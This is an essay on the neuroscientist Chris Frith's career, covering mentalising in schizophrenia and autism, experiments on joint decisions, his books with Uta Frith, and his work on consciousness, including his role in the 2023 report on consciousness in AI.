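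By 2009 Frith considered his prediction that people with schizophrenia would have trouble mentalising "largely confirmed". But poor scores confirm only half of his contrast between schizophrenia and autism, because on most tests someone who sees no intention in a remark gets the same score as someone who wrongly sees a plot in it. *Social Cognitive Performance in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders Compared With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Oliver et al., 2021) pooled studies that had compared the two groups directly and found similar levels of difficulty on such tests.

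To test the contrast properly, researchers have to look at the kind of mistake patients make. Montag and colleagues did this in *Different aspects of theory of mind in paranoid schizophrenia* (2011), showing patients a film about a dinner party and asking what the characters were thinking. Patients with more delusions tended to read too much into the characters' behaviour, as Frith would expect. But those with more negative symptoms tended to miss mental states altogether, which is the error he associated with autism. Because both errors occur in schizophrenia, and some people have both diagnoses, the contrast works better as a description of symptoms than as a way to tell schizophrenia from autism.

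The claim about autism has also been challenged. Many autistic adults pass false-belief tests, although Francesca Happé found that some of them still confused a lie with a joke in more complicated stories. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and called this the *double empathy problem*. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton and colleagues had 311 adults pass a story along chains of people. Autistic chains and mixed chains kept as much of the story as non-autistic chains did. This is weak evidence about mentalising, because retelling a story doesn't require much guessing about hidden motives. The result also gives little support to the idea that communication suffers mainly when the two groups mix, but it does count against any general claim that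 autistic people can't communicate well.

### Working together

Frith and Uta collaborated several times before he retired, although he told Kuper-Smith that they "didn't really work together until we retired". His CV lists a joint paper from 1972 on the "solitaire illusion", in which people misjudge how many items they see because of how the items are grouped, and another from 1974 on movement difficulties in Down syndrome. Both were corresponding authors on the 1995 scanning study. From 2003 to 2006, they held a joint MRC grant of £498,000 for work on autism and social cognition.

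He may mean that they kept separate laboratories and separate main subjects for most of their careers, which is true. But they did discuss their work before then. He told Workman that they talked shop at home and that their children used to get rather cross about it.

### Two people and one decision

Scanning had a drawback for studying social life because the volunteer lies alone in a tube. Frith wanted to know how two people can understand each other. He called this problem *neural hermeneutics*, after the discipline of interpreting texts. A listener forms an idea of what a speaker meant but can never check it directly against the speaker's thoughts. Frith noticed that conversation still works perhaps 90% of the time, and concluded that the brain must have some way of doing this.

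The Interacting Minds project at Aarhus let Frith study people together. It began as a small group and grew into a permanent centre. Like the FIL, it brought together people who were already collaborating, and Frith thinks good research units generally grow from the bottom up.

The project's best-known experiment tested the saying that two heads are better than one. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, including Frith, reported it in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010). Two people sat in the same room, each with a screen. On every trial they saw two brief displays of striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person decided privately whether it was in the first or second display. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

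The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how steeply her accuracy rose as the odd patch became easier to see. They then compared several models of how a pair might combine its opinions. The best one assumed that partners tell each other how confident they are on each trial, and go with whoever is more confident. If *s*₁ is the sensitivity of the better observer and *s*₂ that of the worse one, the model predicts:

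sensitivity of the pair = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) ÷ √2

The division by √2 is there because each person's confidence contains random error. Adding two opinions adds up the useful information, but it also adds up the errors, and two independent errors of equal size combine to √2 times one of them. If the partners are equally good, the pair is √2 times as sensitive as either, an improvement of about 41%. The pair beats its better member only when:

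*s*₂ ÷ *s*₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

If one partner is a fifth as sensitive as the other, the formula gives 1.2 ÷ √2, or about 0.85, so the pair is roughly 15% less sensitive than the better observer alone. This happens because the weaker partner's confidence contains as much random error as the better observer's but much less information. If they knew how reliable each of them was and weighted their opinions accordingly, a weak partner could never make the pair worse than the better observer alone.

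The results fitted the model. Pairs with similar eyesight did better than their better member did alone. When one partner saw much less well than the other, which the researchers could arrange by adding visual noise to that person's screen, the pair did worse than its better member. People needed to talk to get the benefit, but they didn't need feedback on whether their answers were right.

This kind of cooperation suits the task because a person who sees the patch clearly is usually right and knows it. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that taking the more confident of two answers also beat the better individual, even though the people had never met. But on questions that most people get wrong, the more confident answer was more often wrong. Sharing confidence helps a pair only when confidence goes with accuracy, and without feedback the pair can't easily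 tell whether it does.

### Two Heads and What Makes Us Social?

The Friths' two joint books grew out of their 2014 lectures in Paris. They would get the Jean Nicod Prize money only after signing a book contract with MIT Press. On their way to the lectures, they walked down the rue Dante, a street full of comic shops, and decided they would much rather write a comic.

*Two Heads* (2022) is a graphic account of research on social thinking, with Chris and Uta Frith as its main characters. They wrote it with their son Alex, who edits children's science books, and Daniel Locke drew it. The couple chose the experiments and checked the science in the pictures. They worried that the book was too much about themselves, but Alex told them this was normal in comics as long as they came out in a bad light. Chris Frith was pleased with the result, though slightly disappointed that people treated it as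 a graphic novel and not as popular science.

The academic book was due in June 2016, but they did not finish the manuscript until the last day of 2021. MIT Press published it as *What Makes Us Social?* in 2023. It argues that human social life works at two levels. Much of it depends on automatic processes that people share with other animals, such as copying others and learning whom to trust. At the higher level, people can reflect on their own thoughts and tell others about them, which Frith connects with what consciousness is for. By discussing their experiences, they can correct one another, agree on rules and pass on a culture, which in turn changes how each of them thinks and behaves.

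Chris and Uta Frith still disagree about whether people are basically altruistic or selfish. Chris is inclined to think they are altruistic, at least towards their own group, and Uta is inclined to think they are selfish. He and Masahiko Haruno, a neuroscientist in Japan, ran an economic game in which they distracted the players, to see what people do when they have less chance to deliberate. Generous players became more generous and competitive players became more competitive, so the result did not settle the disagreement.

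## How did he come to the 2023 report on AI consciousness, and what was his part in it?

Frith had worked on consciousness for about 25 years before the 2023 report. He wanted to know which brain activity accompanies awareness and how awareness is useful to people. His documented part in the report is small. Like every other author, he joined workshops and reviewed drafts. He published his own view on AI in 2025.

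### From patients' reports to brain activity

In *Address by Professor Chris D. Frith*, his speech on receiving the Fyssen prize, Frith (2010) called schizophrenia a disorder of conscious experience. He pointed out that doctors know about a patient's hallucinated voices only because the patient describes them. Dopamine-blocking drugs could change such experiences, which he saw as clear evidence of a direct link between experience and physical processes in the brain.

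Scanning gave him another way to study that link. Asking a volunteer whether she noticed a picture in the corner of the screen makes her start looking out for pictures, but a scanner can record her brain's response without anyone mentioning the picture. Frith wrote in 2009 that such studies had confirmed how much the brain does without awareness. They did not settle how this activity differs from the activity that goes with awareness.

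*The neural correlates of conscious experience* (1999), which Frith wrote with Perry and Lumer, set out how to look for the difference between brain activity that comes with awareness and activity that does not. Activity during an experiment may reflect the stimulus, the person's behaviour or their experience. People with *blindsight*, who have lost part of their vision through brain damage, can often guess correctly where an object is while insisting that they see nothing. Their brains register the object and guide the answer, so activity that reflects the stimulus or the behaviour is not enough for awareness. Researchers therefore need comparisons in which awareness changes while the stimulus and behaviour stay as constant as possible, and volunteers have to report what they experience. Frith, Perry and Lumer left open whether the difference would lie in where the activity occurs, its timing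 or how brain areas interact.

Beck, Rees, Frith and colleagues put this into practice in 2001 in *Neural correlates of change detection and change blindness*. People often miss a large change in a picture if the screen flickers as it happens. Volunteers in an fMRI scanner looked for such changes, for example in a face, while doing a task with small letters in the centre of the screen. They couldn't read the letters if they looked away, so the task kept their eyes still. It also took up attention, and the researchers could adjust it so that people missed some of the changes.

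Visual areas showed some activity even when people missed a change. When people noticed a change, those areas were more active, and so were parts of the parietal and right prefrontal cortex. This suggests that noticing a change depends on visual areas working with parietal and frontal areas. But a person who notices a change also attends to it and prepares to report it, and the comparison can't separate those processes from the experience. Researchers still disagree about whether the frontal activity is part of the experience or part of what people do with it.

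### Two meetings in May 2001

By then consciousness was an official part of Frith's work. His CV lists a Wellcome Trust grant of £408,565 for 1999 to 2004 on "the neural basis of consciousness and its disorders". He was president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) in 2001. The conference programme (ASSC, 2001) lists him as teaching a workshop on schizophrenia at Duke University on 27 May. He also gave the closing lecture, "Attention to Action and Awareness of Other Minds".

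Two weeks earlier he had spoken at a smaller meeting on Long Island, New York. The programme, The Swartz Foundation's *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), lists his talk as "The importance of other minds". The other speakers included the philosophers David Chalmers and Ned Block and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi.

In *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?*, the philosopher Dietrich wrote that whenever someone proposed a process as the basis of consciousness, the others could imagine a computer carrying it out without being conscious. He thought people would have this intuition even about the correct process, because the intuition comes from being conscious. If he is right, the intuition is poor evidence against conscious machines, but researchers also lose an easy way to recognise the correct process.

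One speaker had a program that played a board game about capturing oases with camels. The program reduced its computation by concentrating on a small part of the board, its "awareness window". When asked whether this made the computer conscious, he replied, "No, not yet; integration is needed." Koch suggested that the first conscious computer might not differ dramatically from the one before it, just as the first conscious animal might have been much like its parents.

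At the end Koch asked who thought a machine could be conscious, and all but one of the roughly 20 participants raised a hand, according to *Editorial Introduction* (2003) in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The editorial doesn't name the exception, so Frith's vote is unknown. Someone could also agree that a machine could be conscious in principle without holding a view about any particular machine.

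### What is consciousness for?

Between 2006 and 2010 Frith gave a lecture called "What is consciousness for?" in Oxford, Cambridge, London, Nijmegen and Paris. In the Fyssen speech he answered that the main function of consciousness is to make possible certain social interactions that only humans have. People can tell one another what they experience, and a group that compares experiences can achieve more than any member alone. His examples were wine tasting, looking for distant galaxies through a telescope and developing moral codes.

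Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, argued that people have very limited access to the processes behind their own actions and perceptions and often explain them wrongly, but that discussion helps them correct these mistakes. His main evidence came from experiments in which two people detected a faint signal better by talking about what they saw.

Frith and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who studies the sense of self, extended the idea to regret in a 2016 paper. A person who regrets something feels that she could and should have acted otherwise. Because this feeling is so unpleasant and hard to step back from, they argued, it makes the group's norms part of how she sees herself. They concluded that conscious experience is necessary for cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what it learned from the last.

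Frith had earlier drawn on economic games to make a similar point about responsibility. In these games, players invest in a common fund, and everyone shares the proceeds. Investment falls over time because some players take a share without contributing, but it recovers if the others can pay to have them fined. Tania Singer and her colleagues found that players punished people they believed were acting freely, but not those following a sheet of instructions. Frith concluded that the experience of being a free agent helps groups cooperate, whether or not free will is an illusion.

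These findings show that people benefit from talking about their experiences. Showing that consciousness exists for that purpose is harder, because two computers could exchange estimates of how reliable their cameras are and make better joint decisions without experiencing anything. The theory also fits human self-reflection better than it fits simple experiences such as pain, which animals and infants probably have but can't describe. Frith later addressed this problem by proposing that simple experiences have a social role too.

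### Why a workspace needs confidence

Frith's work on metacognition brought him closer to the theories the 2023 report would use. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as recognising faces and understanding speech. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all these processes. In higher-order theories, a perception is conscious only if the brain also monitors or represents that perception.

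Researchers had often treated these as rivals. Shea and Frith (2019), in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, argued that the workspace can't work properly unless its broadcasts include a measure of confidence. The reason is that the workspace brings together information from sources that differ in reliability. For two independent estimates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the best combination is:

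(*r*₁*x*₁ + *r*₂*x*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)

Suppose a man walking in fog judges by sight that a barking dog is 10 metres away, and by ear that it is 20 metres away. If his hearing is four times as reliable as his sight, his best estimate is 18 metres. If the workspace broadcast only the two distances, the rest of his brain couldn't weight them by reliability and might simply average them to 15 metres.

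This is a good reason to think that a useful workspace needs confidence estimates, but it doesn't show that such estimates make anything conscious, since weather forecasts also come with probabilities. Baars had already described two kinds of metacognition implied by his theory in 1988, so the idea was less foreign to the theory than the paper's title suggests.

Frith worked on metacognition with Stephen Fleming, a UCL neuroscientist who became a fellow author of the 2023 report. *Metacognition* (2012), which they wrote with Dolan, reviewed how metacognition relates to consciousness. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), written with Heyes, Bang and colleagues, traced metacognition partly to culture.

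Frith developed this in his Bartlett Lecture, which he gave online in January 2022, according to the Experimental Psychology Society's *Sir Frederic Bartlett Lectures*. He argued that metacognitive control becomes conscious only at the top of the brain's hierarchy, where beliefs concern abstract things. A woman can check for rain by looking out of the window, but she can't check most of her beliefs about inflation, so she has to rely on other people for both the beliefs and how confident to be in them. On his home page, Frith concludes that there is no "top" within a single person, because culture controls each person from above while each person tries to influence others.

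### The 2023 report

The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led the report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2023. They and their colleagues asked whether AI systems could have *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Seeing a screen and feeling an itch are conscious experiences in this sense, but the brain's regulation of hormones is not.

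The report adopts *computational functionalism* as a working hypothesis. This is the thesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so what the computer is made of doesn't matter in itself. The report acknowledges that philosophers dispute this thesis, but adopts it for a practical reason. If it is true, researchers can learn whether an AI system is likely to be conscious by studying how it works.

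The report lists 14 *indicator properties*, features taken from scientific theories of consciousness that make a system more likely to be conscious. It doesn't rely on behaviour, because developers can train a system to imitate people while it works in a very different way. Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory, including a workspace with limited capacity and the broadcast of information to all the specialised parts, and another four come from higher-order theories. The report doesn't set a pass mark. How likely a system is to be conscious depends on how closely it matches the indicators, how good the evidence for each theory is, and how likely computational functionalism is to be true.

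They applied the list to large language models and several other systems, including one that controlled the body of a virtual rodent. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, a verdict that covers only systems available in 2023. But they concluded that engineers could build most of the indicators separately with standard methods, and saw no obvious barrier to building a conscious system if computational functionalism is true.

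### What Frith contributed

According to the authorship statement, Butlin and Long planned the project and formed its core ideas. Butlin drafted most of the text, with substantial contributions from Long, and three other authors, not including Frith, wrote first drafts of particular parts. The statement says that all 19 authors took part in workshops where they planned the report, developed the ideas and reviewed drafts. Frith is listed ninth, but most of the names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he did.

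There seems to be no public explanation of why Butlin and Long invited him. His work with Fleming and his paper with Shea would have been good reasons, and several indicators resemble things he had studied:

| Indicator | Related work by Frith |
|---|---|
| Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise | Shea and Frith on confidence in the workspace |
| A strong tendency to update beliefs in line with that monitoring | The Bartlett Lecture on confidence and belief |
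| Predictive coding in perception | Fletcher and Frith on hallucinations and delusions |
| A model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs | The forward model in his account of delusions of control |

These ideas were common in the field, and some of his co-authors worked on them too, so the resemblance doesn't show that Frith put them on the list. The list leaves out his most distinctive idea, since none of the 14 indicators requires a system to share experiences with others or learn from them.

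### The quarrel over integrated information theory

The report left out one prominent theory, Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Under this theory, two machines could run the same program and differ in consciousness because of their hardware, which is incompatible with computational functionalism.

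In September 2023 Frith and more than 100 other researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. The University of London lists him as an author of a 2025 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* that called the theory unscientific because its core claims can't be tested even in principle. This is a much harsher judgement than the one in the AI report, whose authors excluded the theory only because it didn't fit their working hypothesis.

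The theory's defenders reply that it has led to successful experiments. They point to a method in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. The response is more complex in people who are awake than in people in dreamless sleep or under certain anaesthetics. This achievement makes "pseudoscience" look like the wrong word for the research, but it does less to support the theory's core claim, because other theories also predict complex activity in a conscious brain.

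### What Frith has said about AI himself

In August 2023 Frith was one of ten experts who answered questions for LeDoux, Birch and colleagues in *Consciousness beyond the human case*. The LSE describes the feature as an attempt to find out what researchers studying AI consciousness and those studying animal consciousness can learn from each other.

Frith wrote about language models as sole author in *Sharing the World* (2025). The paper starts with the puzzle of why the world seems to stay still even though people's eyes move constantly. The brain achieves this stability partly by using copies of movement commands, which also figure in Frith's account of delusions of control. In this paper, he argued that the copies help the brain build an *allocentric* map, which records where objects are relative to one another, wherever the viewer is, unlike an *egocentric* map, which records where they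 are relative to the viewer's body.

He connected the allocentric map with consciousness through a patient known as DF. Brain damage left her unaware of the shapes of objects, but her hand still adjusts correctly when she grasps them. In one experiment she could judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but had trouble judging which was nearer to a cross. Frith inferred that she can't consciously see shapes because she lacks an allocentric representation of them. One patient is a narrow basis for a general claim, but he also cited a review that found conscious perception tends to be more allocentric than action.

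Animals that live in the same place map the same objects, so their maps come to agree even if they never communicate. Frith called this a form of common knowledge and thought it would help them coordinate. This gave a social role to the simpler kind of consciousness that his earlier theory had neglected. He suggested that people can hold a conversation because they share a map of meanings in much the same way.

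Frith thought a language model might acquire this map of meanings too, because it learns from a vast amount of human writing. But he thought each person, unlike a model, also has a position on the map, which comes from that person's experiences and culture. A language model can express many points of view and shifts between them with the context, though in his words, such models "do not have their own point of view".

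Frith asked whether a language model is conscious but didn't answer directly. His argument suggests that such models lack something that human consciousness has, though he didn't claim that consciousness requires it. The argument also depends on how a system is built. An AI agent that kept a lasting memory of its dealings with people might acquire something closer to a personal history, which would weaken the argument.

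### Since the report

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2026), the journal successor to the report, appeared online in 2025 and in print in June 2026. Its 20 authors include everyone who wrote the 2023 report except Frith. The two additions are Chalmers and the philosopher Tim Bayne, who were both thanked in the first report for their help. Frith's absence seems to have no public explanation, and it isn't evidence that he changed his mind.

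In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth questioned the report's working hypothesis that computation is enough for consciousness, and argued that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thought conscious AI was unlikely on current trajectories but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, a system could have all 14 indicators and still experience nothing. Frith's 2025 paper doesn't discuss whether computation is enough. He noted only that similarity to the human nervous system, a major reason for thinking that some animals are conscious, doesn't help in judging a machine.
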